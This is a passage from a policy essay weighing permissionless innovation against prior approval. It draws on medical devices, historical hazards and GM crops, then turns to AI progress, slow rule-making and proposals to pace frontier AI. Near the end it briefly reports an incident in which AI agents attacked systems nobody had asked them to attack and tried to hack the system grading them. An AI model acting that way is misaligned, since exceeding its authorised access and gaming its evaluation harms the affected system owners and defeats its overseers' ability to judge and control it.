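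The 2015 result is also what one would expect if the improvement in the 1990s was an artefact of changing records, because by 2015 the database had long covered every kind of report. The liability explanation has a weakness too, because the makers of 56 device types in the study may have lost less legal protection than the theory requires. Those devices moved to Class I after 1996, the year the Supreme Court ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* that clearance through the usual Class II route did not generally block injury claims. The difference between large and small companies is harder to explain without liability, which makes liability a plausible cause, though not a proven one.

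Liability is also weakest against the companies that respond most to lighter rules. After devices left Class III, the companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced. The smallest companies increased their patents the most, and they are also the ones that can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Rogers suggests requiring companies below a certain size to carry insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check their products.

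Rogers also estimates that moving devices from Class III to Class II makes them more dangerous only if the device type is less than about 30 years old. For a move to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. These numbers are uncertain because they come from fitting a straight line to scattered results, but it makes sense that deregulation is safer for older types, since engineers know how those devices fail and have written standards to prevent it. More than 80 percent of Class III device types are already more than 30 years old.

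That doesn't mean the FDA could safely move them all. Fiedler notes that the devices the FDA chose to move from Class III differ a lot from those it kept there, and Rogers accepts that the results apply to the less risky devices in each class. Fiedler also asks why the matched devices were in different classes if they were so similar. He finds the overall effect on welfare unclear, partly because nobody knows how much of a patent's market value is a gain to society after research costs. But he accepts the central result that classification can have big effects on patents and entry.

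### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to hold for AI is that approval keeps newcomers out, because the cause has little to do with medicine. A fixed cost of $24 million or $75 million is small for a large manufacturer but can bankrupt a new one. The effect in AI would depend on what the law covered. A rule limited to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would mostly affect companies that already spend more than these amounts on training one model. If the rule covered every AI product, it would probably stop many small companies from starting.

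None of the studies covers products that faced neither approval nor liability, which is roughly the position Section 230 gave online platforms over their users' posts. Britain in the 1960s had a safety committee, the 1992 law kept the FDA's standard of proof, and the makers of deregulated devices could be sued. Rogers's results give some support to letting AI companies release products freely and making them pay for the harm, but none to letting them release products freely while also shielding them from lawsuits.

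Rogers's devices were established products, too, and each accident injured one patient at a time. No AI model has been on sale for anything like 30 years, and an average over past releases can miss a rare disaster. Suppose one drug approval in 500 leads to a disaster on the scale of Vioxx. A study of 250 approvals would have about a 61 percent chance of including none, and in that case the researchers would reasonably conclude that faster approval had caused very few deaths.

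## Comparisons across many technologies

Anyone can pick technologies to suit either side of this argument. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) conclude from thalidomide and aviation that good regulation is the foundation of innovation. They credit safety rules with cutting the chance of a fatal crash from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million, although jet engines and better radar arrived over the same years. Thierer draws the opposite conclusion from the telephone and the camera. Other researchers have collected more cases, but each collection covers only part of the historical record.

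A technology that worries people may or may not be harmful, and a government may or may not restrict it early. These four combinations leave very different evidence.

| | The technology was harmful | The technology was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Government left it alone or acted late | Many victims, as with asbestos | Visible benefits, as with the telephone |
| Government restricted it early | No victims to count | No benefits to count |

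Historians know most about the top row. To find out whether precaution works, one has to know about the bottom row too.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, is the best-known collection of missed warnings. It contains 14 histories of hazards, from X-rays to mad cow disease. Asbestos had the longest delay. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust injured people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there.

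The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards that scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. In every case, governments had treated something as harmless until evidence of harm emerged. The agency acknowledges that many of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on chlorofluorocarbons, had helped discover the hole in the ozone layer. Such contributors knew their subjects well, but a collection of only missed warnings can't show how often warnings are right.

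The editors saw this problem and invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary. Some people recommended the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a catalogue of about 25 supposed scares. The editors offered to print the half dozen strongest cases, but those who had recommended the catalogue declined after looking at it more closely.

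The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added nine more missed warnings, including tobacco smoke and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. It also has a chapter on false alarms. In that chapter, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that other writers had called over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and scientists later became at least 67 percent confident that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified:

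- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate everyone against swine flu after 12 soldiers fell ill and one died. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the programme itself caused some deaths.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because officials believed it caused cancer in people.
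- The FDA was slow to allow food companies to kill germs with radiation.

Only the last two restricted a technology. The swine flu programme rushed a vaccine into use, and the corn decision led to more corn.

Hansen and Tickner found that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases and that the science was unsettled in another third. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

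The count is too weak to support that. Hansen and Tickner don't count an unnecessary rule as a false alarm until scientists stop arguing about the risk, but the rule costs just as much in the meantime. Their main example of an unsettled risk is mobile phones, and in 2024 a review for the World Health Organization found that phones probably don't cause brain cancer. A rule can also cost too much when the risk is real. Among just the four false alarms and the 30 or so real risks, about one case in eight was a false alarm.

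A more neutral sample gives a much higher figure. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies over health risks between 1948 and 1971, which Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book. In light of later science, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 percent) mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. This doesn't contradict Hansen and Tickner's result, because they counted government measures and Mazur counted warnings. Warnings were more likely to be true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage made no difference.

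Whether governments should act on warnings depends on the gains and costs of acting as well as the 42 percent rate of false alarms. A government that acted on all 31 warnings would have benefited overall if the average gain from preventing a real harm was more than 13/18, or about 72 percent, of the average cost of a needless rule. Preventing the harm from asbestos would easily meet that threshold, but preventing a mild side effect of a food additive might not.

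### Technopanics

Thierer catalogues "technopanics", his word for exaggerated public fears of new technologies, over the telegraph, the telephone, the camera, the transistor, caller ID, radio tags, Gmail and location tracking on phones. In 1858 the *New York Times* complained that the telegraph was "too fast for the truth". Thierer argues that people resisted each technology, then adapted to it, and soon treated it as normal.

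He chose cases where people had adapted, just as the European Environment Agency chose cases where governments had been too slow. All eight of his cases also involve communications or information, so, like Dickinson's examples, they provide little evidence about physically dangerous technologies.

Law did more to protect privacy from new technologies than Thierer's account suggests. He writes that Americans in the 1960s feared that transistors would let anyone bug private conversations, and that no wave of bugging followed. But in 1968 Congress made most private bugging a federal crime and restricted the sale of bugging devices. Federal rules also required telephone companies to let callers hide their numbers from caller ID for free. Thierer called worries about location tracking overblown because Apple and Google were not sharing the data. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined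 the largest American phone carriers nearly $200 million for sharing their customers' locations without proper consent, though the carriers fought the fines in court.

Thierer accepts that adapting sometimes includes legal remedies. Read this way, his cases are fairly good evidence that after-the-fact regulation can deal with threats to privacy, but weaker evidence that society would have managed without regulation.

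### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are better evidence of what countries lose through precaution, because some countries grew them while others kept them out. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies from around the world. They found that, on average, the crops had raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and had cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent.

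Farmers who choose a new seed may be better at farming anyway, so an experiment in Bangladesh is more convincing than a comparison of farmers who chose the seed with those who didn't. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned villages to receive either an insect-resistant aubergine or an ordinary one. They reported in 2021 that the modified plant raised yields by 51 percent and cut spending on pesticides by 37.5 percent. India had put an indefinite hold on the same kind of aubergine in 2010.

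The highest estimates of harm from delay concern golden rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over about a decade. They assumed that the rice was ready and that people would eat it. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover replied in 2016 that early versions had yielded poorly in field trials, so regulation had caused only part of the delay.

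The feared harm to people who eat these crops has not appeared. In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies found no good evidence that modified food was riskier than other food. The fear would therefore probably count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, at least where it led to a ban. The crops have caused some problems on farms, especially weeds that resist weedkiller, and the same committee found no sign that they had made American yields grow faster. But the large losses in countries like India show that a needless restriction can be expensive.

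### Technologies that societies declined

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, has looked for cases where somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would have fallen on others. The group has investigated three cases. It finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, so its cases are not a representative sample.

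| Technology | Estimated loss | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners who oppose experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, often after accidents |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in total | Research ethics boards |

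The estimates come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are very rough. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a separate AI Impacts summary, puts the loss from the missing vaccine trials at "many thousands of lives" and billions or trillions of dollars. The figure for cooling the planet depends on the method working without serious side effects, which nobody has shown. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists 11 kinds of case that AI Impacts has not investigated, including modified crops and chlorofluorocarbons.

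Opponents object to experiments partly because the method has not been proved safe, but researchers can't find out whether it is safe without experiments. If the opposition continues, they may never find out. AI Impacts describes a similar problem in nuclear power, where building fewer reactors meant learning less about how to build them cheaply. In these cases, the restriction prevented both learning by doing and some of the research that learning by waiting requires.

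The cases are evidence, though not very strong evidence, against the common idea that somebody will inevitably build any profitable technology, because it is unclear who would have made the profit. Most of the benefit of a cooler climate or cleaner air would go to the public, so a company that gave up the technology may have had little to gain from it. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt its cases.

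### How long the response took

When a technology turns out to be harmful, people may be slow to notice the harm, or may notice it early but be slow to act. The dates below are approximate, and those for boilers and petrol apply to the United States.

| | In use from | First serious warning | Main control | Years of use before the warning | Years from warning to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
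| Boilers on western steamboats | 1811 | 1816 | 1852 | 5 | 36 |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1975 | None | 53 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons | 1930 | 1974 | 1987 | 44 | 13 |

**Steam boilers** were obviously deadly. Several western states passed inspection laws from 1826 onward, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls them virtually ineffective because each covered only travel within the state. In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That year Congress passed the first federal safety regulation in the United States, but gave it little force.

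The U.S. Congress passed a much stricter law in August 1852. Inspectors had to examine hulls, boilers and engines, and a steamboat could not get its papers to carry passengers until it complied, a form of prior approval. The law also introduced new safety devices, reformed the profession of steamboat engineer and created a federal inspection service (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

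*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives annual figures for explosions, deaths and distances travelled on the western rivers. Adding up those figures gives these rates per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths from explosions |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–45, after the first law | 10 | 77 |
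| 1846–52 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–60, after the second law | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues find that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first and that the 1838 law did not. But they stress that boilers had been getting safer from the beginning. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers stopped when the boat did. Shortly before 1852, many owners installed separate pumps that kept running. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have mattered more than federal rules. The government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to blow up test boilers in the 1830s, and in 1849 it printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the results.

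They are right about the long-run trend in explosions, but deaths per mile rose by about 30 percent between 1839–45 and 1846–52, though a few large disasters can move that figure a lot. The explosion rate then fell by 72 percent between 1852 and 1853. Better pumps and wider knowledge spread gradually, so they can't easily explain such a sudden drop, and the strict law probably saved many lives.

The worst disaster happened despite inspection. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, grossly overloaded with freed Union prisoners, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The 1852 law was in force at the time, although Design World attributes the disaster partly to a lack of boiler regulations. In 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring boilers and inspecting the ones it insured, which gave a private company a financial reason to prevent explosions.

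Factory boilers, which the federal steamboat law did not cover, kept exploding. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for building boilers. Manufacturers then faced different rules in different states, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a professional body, published a common code that most states later made law. Boilers became safe through a mix of invention, insurance, private standards and compulsory inspection.

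**Leaded petrol** is the worst case of ignoring a warning. In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Public health officials warned of lead poisoning in 1922, before the fuel went on sale. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after going violently mad. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and its maker, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales in 1925.

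A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then studied 252 drivers and garage workers for about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might cause harm that such a short study could not detect. It asked for further research at public expense, which the government never funded. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next forty years, most of the research came from an industry-funded laboratory in Cincinnati. Robert Kehoe, who ran it, was also Ethyl's medical adviser and maintained that the lead in people's bodies was natural and harmless at ordinary levels.

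In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would. American regulators began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. Average lead levels in American children's blood fell by more than 90 percent after the late 1970s.

Michael McFarland and colleagues used a model of past exposure to estimate in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. American car racing also provided a natural experiment, because it was exempt from the ban and the racing company NASCAR used leaded fuel until 2007. Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik found in 2021 that after NASCAR switched to unleaded fuel, deaths among elderly people near the tracks fell compared with deaths elsewhere.

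Learning by doing failed with leaded petrol because almost everyone breathed the lead. Doctors had no unexposed group for comparison, and no one could trace a particular child's lower IQ to petrol. The industry also controlled most of the research. Sales stopped for a year while officials carried out a short review, so leaded petrol was not a pure case of permissionless innovation. That review cleared the product, and a formal approval requirement might have done the same.

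**Chlorofluorocarbons** (CFCs), which include Midgley's freon, replaced flammable or poisonous refrigerator gases around 1930 and passed every safety test then known. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Prior approval in 1930 would not have stopped CFCs, because nobody suspected this kind of harm. The European Environment Agency accepts that some of the harms in its histories could not have been foreseen.

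The response to the warning was quick by historical standards. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1977 as a precaution, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone and several years before most of Europe did the same. Farman and two colleagues reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to halve production under the Montreal Protocol. They later adopted a full phase-out, which rich countries completed in 1996 and poorer ones in 2010.

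Several things made these gases easier to control than lead or carbon dioxide. A few companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, supported a treaty once it expected to sell substitutes. The substitutes cost more at first, but Gans notes that regulation encouraged research to improve them. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they detected new emissions of a banned CFC. Others traced these largely to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

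The gases last for decades, so scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition until about 2066. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues published a simulation of a world without controls, in which about two-thirds of the ozone disappeared by 2065. The phase-out is a success for after-the-fact regulation, but it worked because the damage built up slowly enough for people to discover it and stop. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that this was partly luck. If the industry had used bromine instead of chlorine, ozone loss might have been catastrophic worldwide by the 1970s, before scientists understood the cause.

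### What never enters the record

When people abandon a technology, researchers can only estimate the benefits it would have had, such as the number of children golden rice would have saved in India. Sometimes they can learn from a country that went ahead. India, for example, can study the results of growing genetically modified aubergines in Bangladesh. No country can provide similar evidence about deliberately cooling the planet, because none has tried it.

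When a precaution prevents harm, nobody can identify the people it saved. In the early 1970s the United States banned meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease, from human food and animal feed. The European Environment Agency thinks this may have helped the country avoid mad cow disease. A successful precaution can even look like a false alarm. The agency gives the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, as a possible example. Companies and governments spent perhaps $300 billion on repairs and little went wrong, which is what one would expect whether the repairs had fixed a serious problem or there had never been one. Some countries that did much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that part of the money was wasted.

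The last gap is survivorship bias, which also affects the nuclear record. Thierer quotes the writer Joel Garreau, who says of end-of-the-world predictions that "none of them has yet borne fruit", but if one had, people might not have survived to write about it.

### How much of the record was permissionless

Most of the technologies in the two main catalogues reached the public without anyone's approval, though classifying them takes some judgement. Of the European Environment Agency's 14 case histories from 2001, nine concern products or practices that people could mostly introduce without permission, including asbestos, benzene, X-rays and CFCs. Four concern products that officials had approved, which shows that prior approval can fail too. One of these was DES, a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The remaining case, overfishing,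 fits neither group well.

Several technologies on Thierer's list were not fully permissionless. The telegraph, the camera, the transistor and Gmail mostly qualify, but the telephone was a regulated monopoly for much of its history, caller ID needed the consent of state regulators, and radio tags and mobile phones use frequencies that the government controls.

That makes 13 of 22 technologies, or about 60 percent, that began as permissionless. The figure doesn't measure how often such technologies turn out well, because one list was chosen for its failures and the other for its successes. It would be close to zero if "permissionless" meant that special rules never came. Governments eventually banned asbestos and CFCs, and they restricted how people may use cameras and hidden microphones. Gmail now has to follow European data protection law.

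## The speed of AI progress and the speed of rule-making

Governments took 13 years after the first serious warning to control CFCs, and decades longer to control steamboat boilers and leaded petrol. CFC molecules were the same in 1987 as in 1974, so what scientists had learned about them in the meantime still applied. Critics of permissionless innovation argue that AI is different because companies release new versions every few months, and trial and error works only if a society can notice a harm and respond before the next version arrives.

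### How fast the models improve

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

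By one measure, models are improving at AI research faster than before. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended AI research problems for 20 models and 24 human experts. Each model or person chose the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them for everybody. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency on this measure doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

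If one ignores computing time, the models' final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period, with no acceleration. So recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but their best answers are improving no faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback, which much real research lacks.

More direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when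 other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. All the estimates are above 1, so Anthropic has probably sped up, but the factor of two is uncertain.

### How fast people take it up

More than a billion people now use AI. In the United States, it passed the halfway mark sooner than any of the obvious comparisons.

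| Technology | On offer from | Half of American households or adults | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1877 | 1946 | 69 |
| Electricity at home | 1882 | About 1925 | 43 |
| Internet, after it fully opened to business | 1995 | 2000 | 5 |
| Generative AI, from ChatGPT's release | 2022 | 2025 | Under 3 |

The last row comes from surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because a telephone company had to run a wire to each house, whereas anyone who already owned a phone or a computer could try ChatGPT by opening a website.

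In the same surveys, people also used generative AI for only about 5.7 percent of their working hours, and the Census Bureau found in late 2025 that only about a tenth of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services. Programmers adopted AI much faster. Anthropic put its coding agent, Claude Code, on general sale in May 2025, and by early 2026 it was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

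### How long the rules take

Legislatures can act quickly when a bill is already waiting, as Congress did when it passed the 1938 drug law about eight months after the elixir deaths. The European Union's AI Act is a more typical case, though legislators had the advantage of starting work before any disaster.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with its obligations starting in stages. The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. On that timetable the high-risk rules, which are the core of the law, would start to apply six years and eight months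 after the proposal, still about half the time it took to control CFCs.

It is slow for AI, though. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, which sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them midway through the negotiations.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (timed by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At four months per doubling, the 40 months between the Act's proposal and its entry into force would allow ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. A time horizon of ten minutes at the proposal would grow to about a month of work by the time the law took effect. Even the eight months that the 1938 drug law took would allow a fourfold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will hold that long,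 but even at a much slower pace, AI capabilities would grow substantially before an ordinary statute took effect.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In the four years before he made that comparison, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

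Regulators who already have the power to act are much faster. Italy's data protection authority used Europe's general privacy law to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. It let the service return within about a month, once OpenAI had made changes. This supports Dickinson's view that general laws cope better with new technology than special ones. But general laws only help with the harms they cover, and no privacy regulator has authority over, for example, a model that helps to design its successor.

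### Why a clean record expires

Suppose a model has completed a million tasks without a serious accident. If the tasks are independent and similar, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious accidents is below about three per million tasks (in general, 3 divided by the number of tasks). As in Gans's model, this record applies only to the version people used, unless someone can show that its successor is similar in the ways that matter. Customers will also give the successor harder tasks because it can do them.

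Even a small risk per version adds up over many versions. If each new version of an AI system has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious new danger, and versions arrive every two months, the chance that at least one does so within three years is about 60 percent. By comparison, it took around four years to expose the harm thalidomide caused, and the drug didn't change during that time.

A weak model's bad behavior is better evidence about stronger models than its good behavior is. If it lies to its users, its makers have reason to worry about a stronger model trained by similar methods, but if it doesn't, it may just have been unable to lie well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses a related argument to explain why he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would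 have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He believes today's models can teach researchers a great deal. If he is right, waiting in order to learn was nearly useless a few years ago and has become valuable only now, when there may be little time left to do it.

Engineers in other fields also deal with this problem. Carmakers release new models every year, but old crash tests remain useful because the physics of a crash doesn't change. Some AI failures may also persist from one version to the next. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. Regulators could therefore test each new version for known failures, but this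 would not find new kinds of failure.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

The best reply to all this is that AI's capabilities can advance faster than its use spreads. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and object to treating it as a separate species. In their account, companies first have to turn a new method into reliable products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Both steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Edison opened his first power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920, because owners had to redesign the factories to benefit from them. On this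 view, society will have decades to notice AI's harms and respond.

This argument does not depend on capabilities stalling, so high scores on a mathematics benchmark do not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They warn that readers who came to agree with the thesis because of GPT-5's disappointing release might have misunderstood it.

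In 2026 Narayanan extended the argument to AI research, in response to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research work AI was doing. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship new versions only moderately faster, and that it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects humans to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work that falls between tasks. People would then remain a bottleneck, which he welcomes because it keeps them in control.

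METR's study is evidence against Narayanan's view, at least for one company. It estimated how fast the models themselves were improving, which is closer to what he doubts than a count of automated tasks. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He could answer that METR mostly measured well-defined tasks, the kind he expects AI to take over. But he doesn't dismiss the danger of a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than thresholds for computing power or harm.

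Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A hospital that takes ten years to buy a diagnostic system won't suffer from its errors in the meantime, but a criminal can start using AI without a long purchasing process. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to hack the system that was grading their performance, so the trouble began in training or testing, before slow adoption by customers could have made any difference.

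### How far apart the forecasts are

Informed people disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will be able to do most office work. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

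In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than *top* experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for research than on the best human team without AI. Both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown.

The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study, which explains some of the difference but surely not two decades of it. People who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised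 in six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Still, 18 months is a short test, and people who are right about next year's models may be wrong about when AI can replace lawyers.

The forecasts also change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50 percent chance that fully automated AI research would arrive before 2029. By November all the project's forecasters thought it was likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's heavily redacted report. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by then at under 4 percent. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

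A legislature cannot wait for the forecasters to agree. A law that takes three years to write would be in place decades before the AI that people worry about most if the panel is right, but would come too late if the AI Futures Project is right.

### Obsolete rules and faster defence

Fast change is also a reason not to write rules early. A contributor to Lawfare complains that many American bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not cover future models. The AI Act has already had this problem. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that could match it, came out four months after the Act entered into force and took about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

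This is a good objection to permanently fixing a number in a statute. It is a weaker objection to early rules in general, since legislators can let an agency adjust the number, as the AI Act does. NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA two and a half years after issuing them, and the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend changes as the regulator learns. Waiting for harm doesn't solve the problem either, because a law written in response to an accident is designed for the model that caused it and may be out of date on the day it passes.

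Defenders of fast progress add that better AI means better protection. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. An AI system that can find flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them before an attacker exploits them. But somebody has to install the fix. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it exploited.

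This argument is hard to reconcile with the reply that AI adoption is slow. If institutions take years to adopt AI, they will also take years to adopt AI defences, while attackers can start at once. Defence is likely to keep up best where one company can update everyone's software overnight, as browser makers do, and worst in hospitals and power plants with old equipment.

### Proposals to control the pace

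A government could slow down the technology instead of speeding up the rules. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. Supporters call this "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

The following week Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four ways to do it:

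- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a ban on using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends
- a cap on the risk that each company may create, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month

They regard the risk cap as the ideal, but also as the hardest to run well, because so much depends on the assessors' judgement.

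In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development. He cited the acceleration in AI research and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, and argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Second, companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on limits. Third, the United States would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

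His November essay proposed legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself and is delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain, and in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) did the same for a stricter rule.

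| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days |
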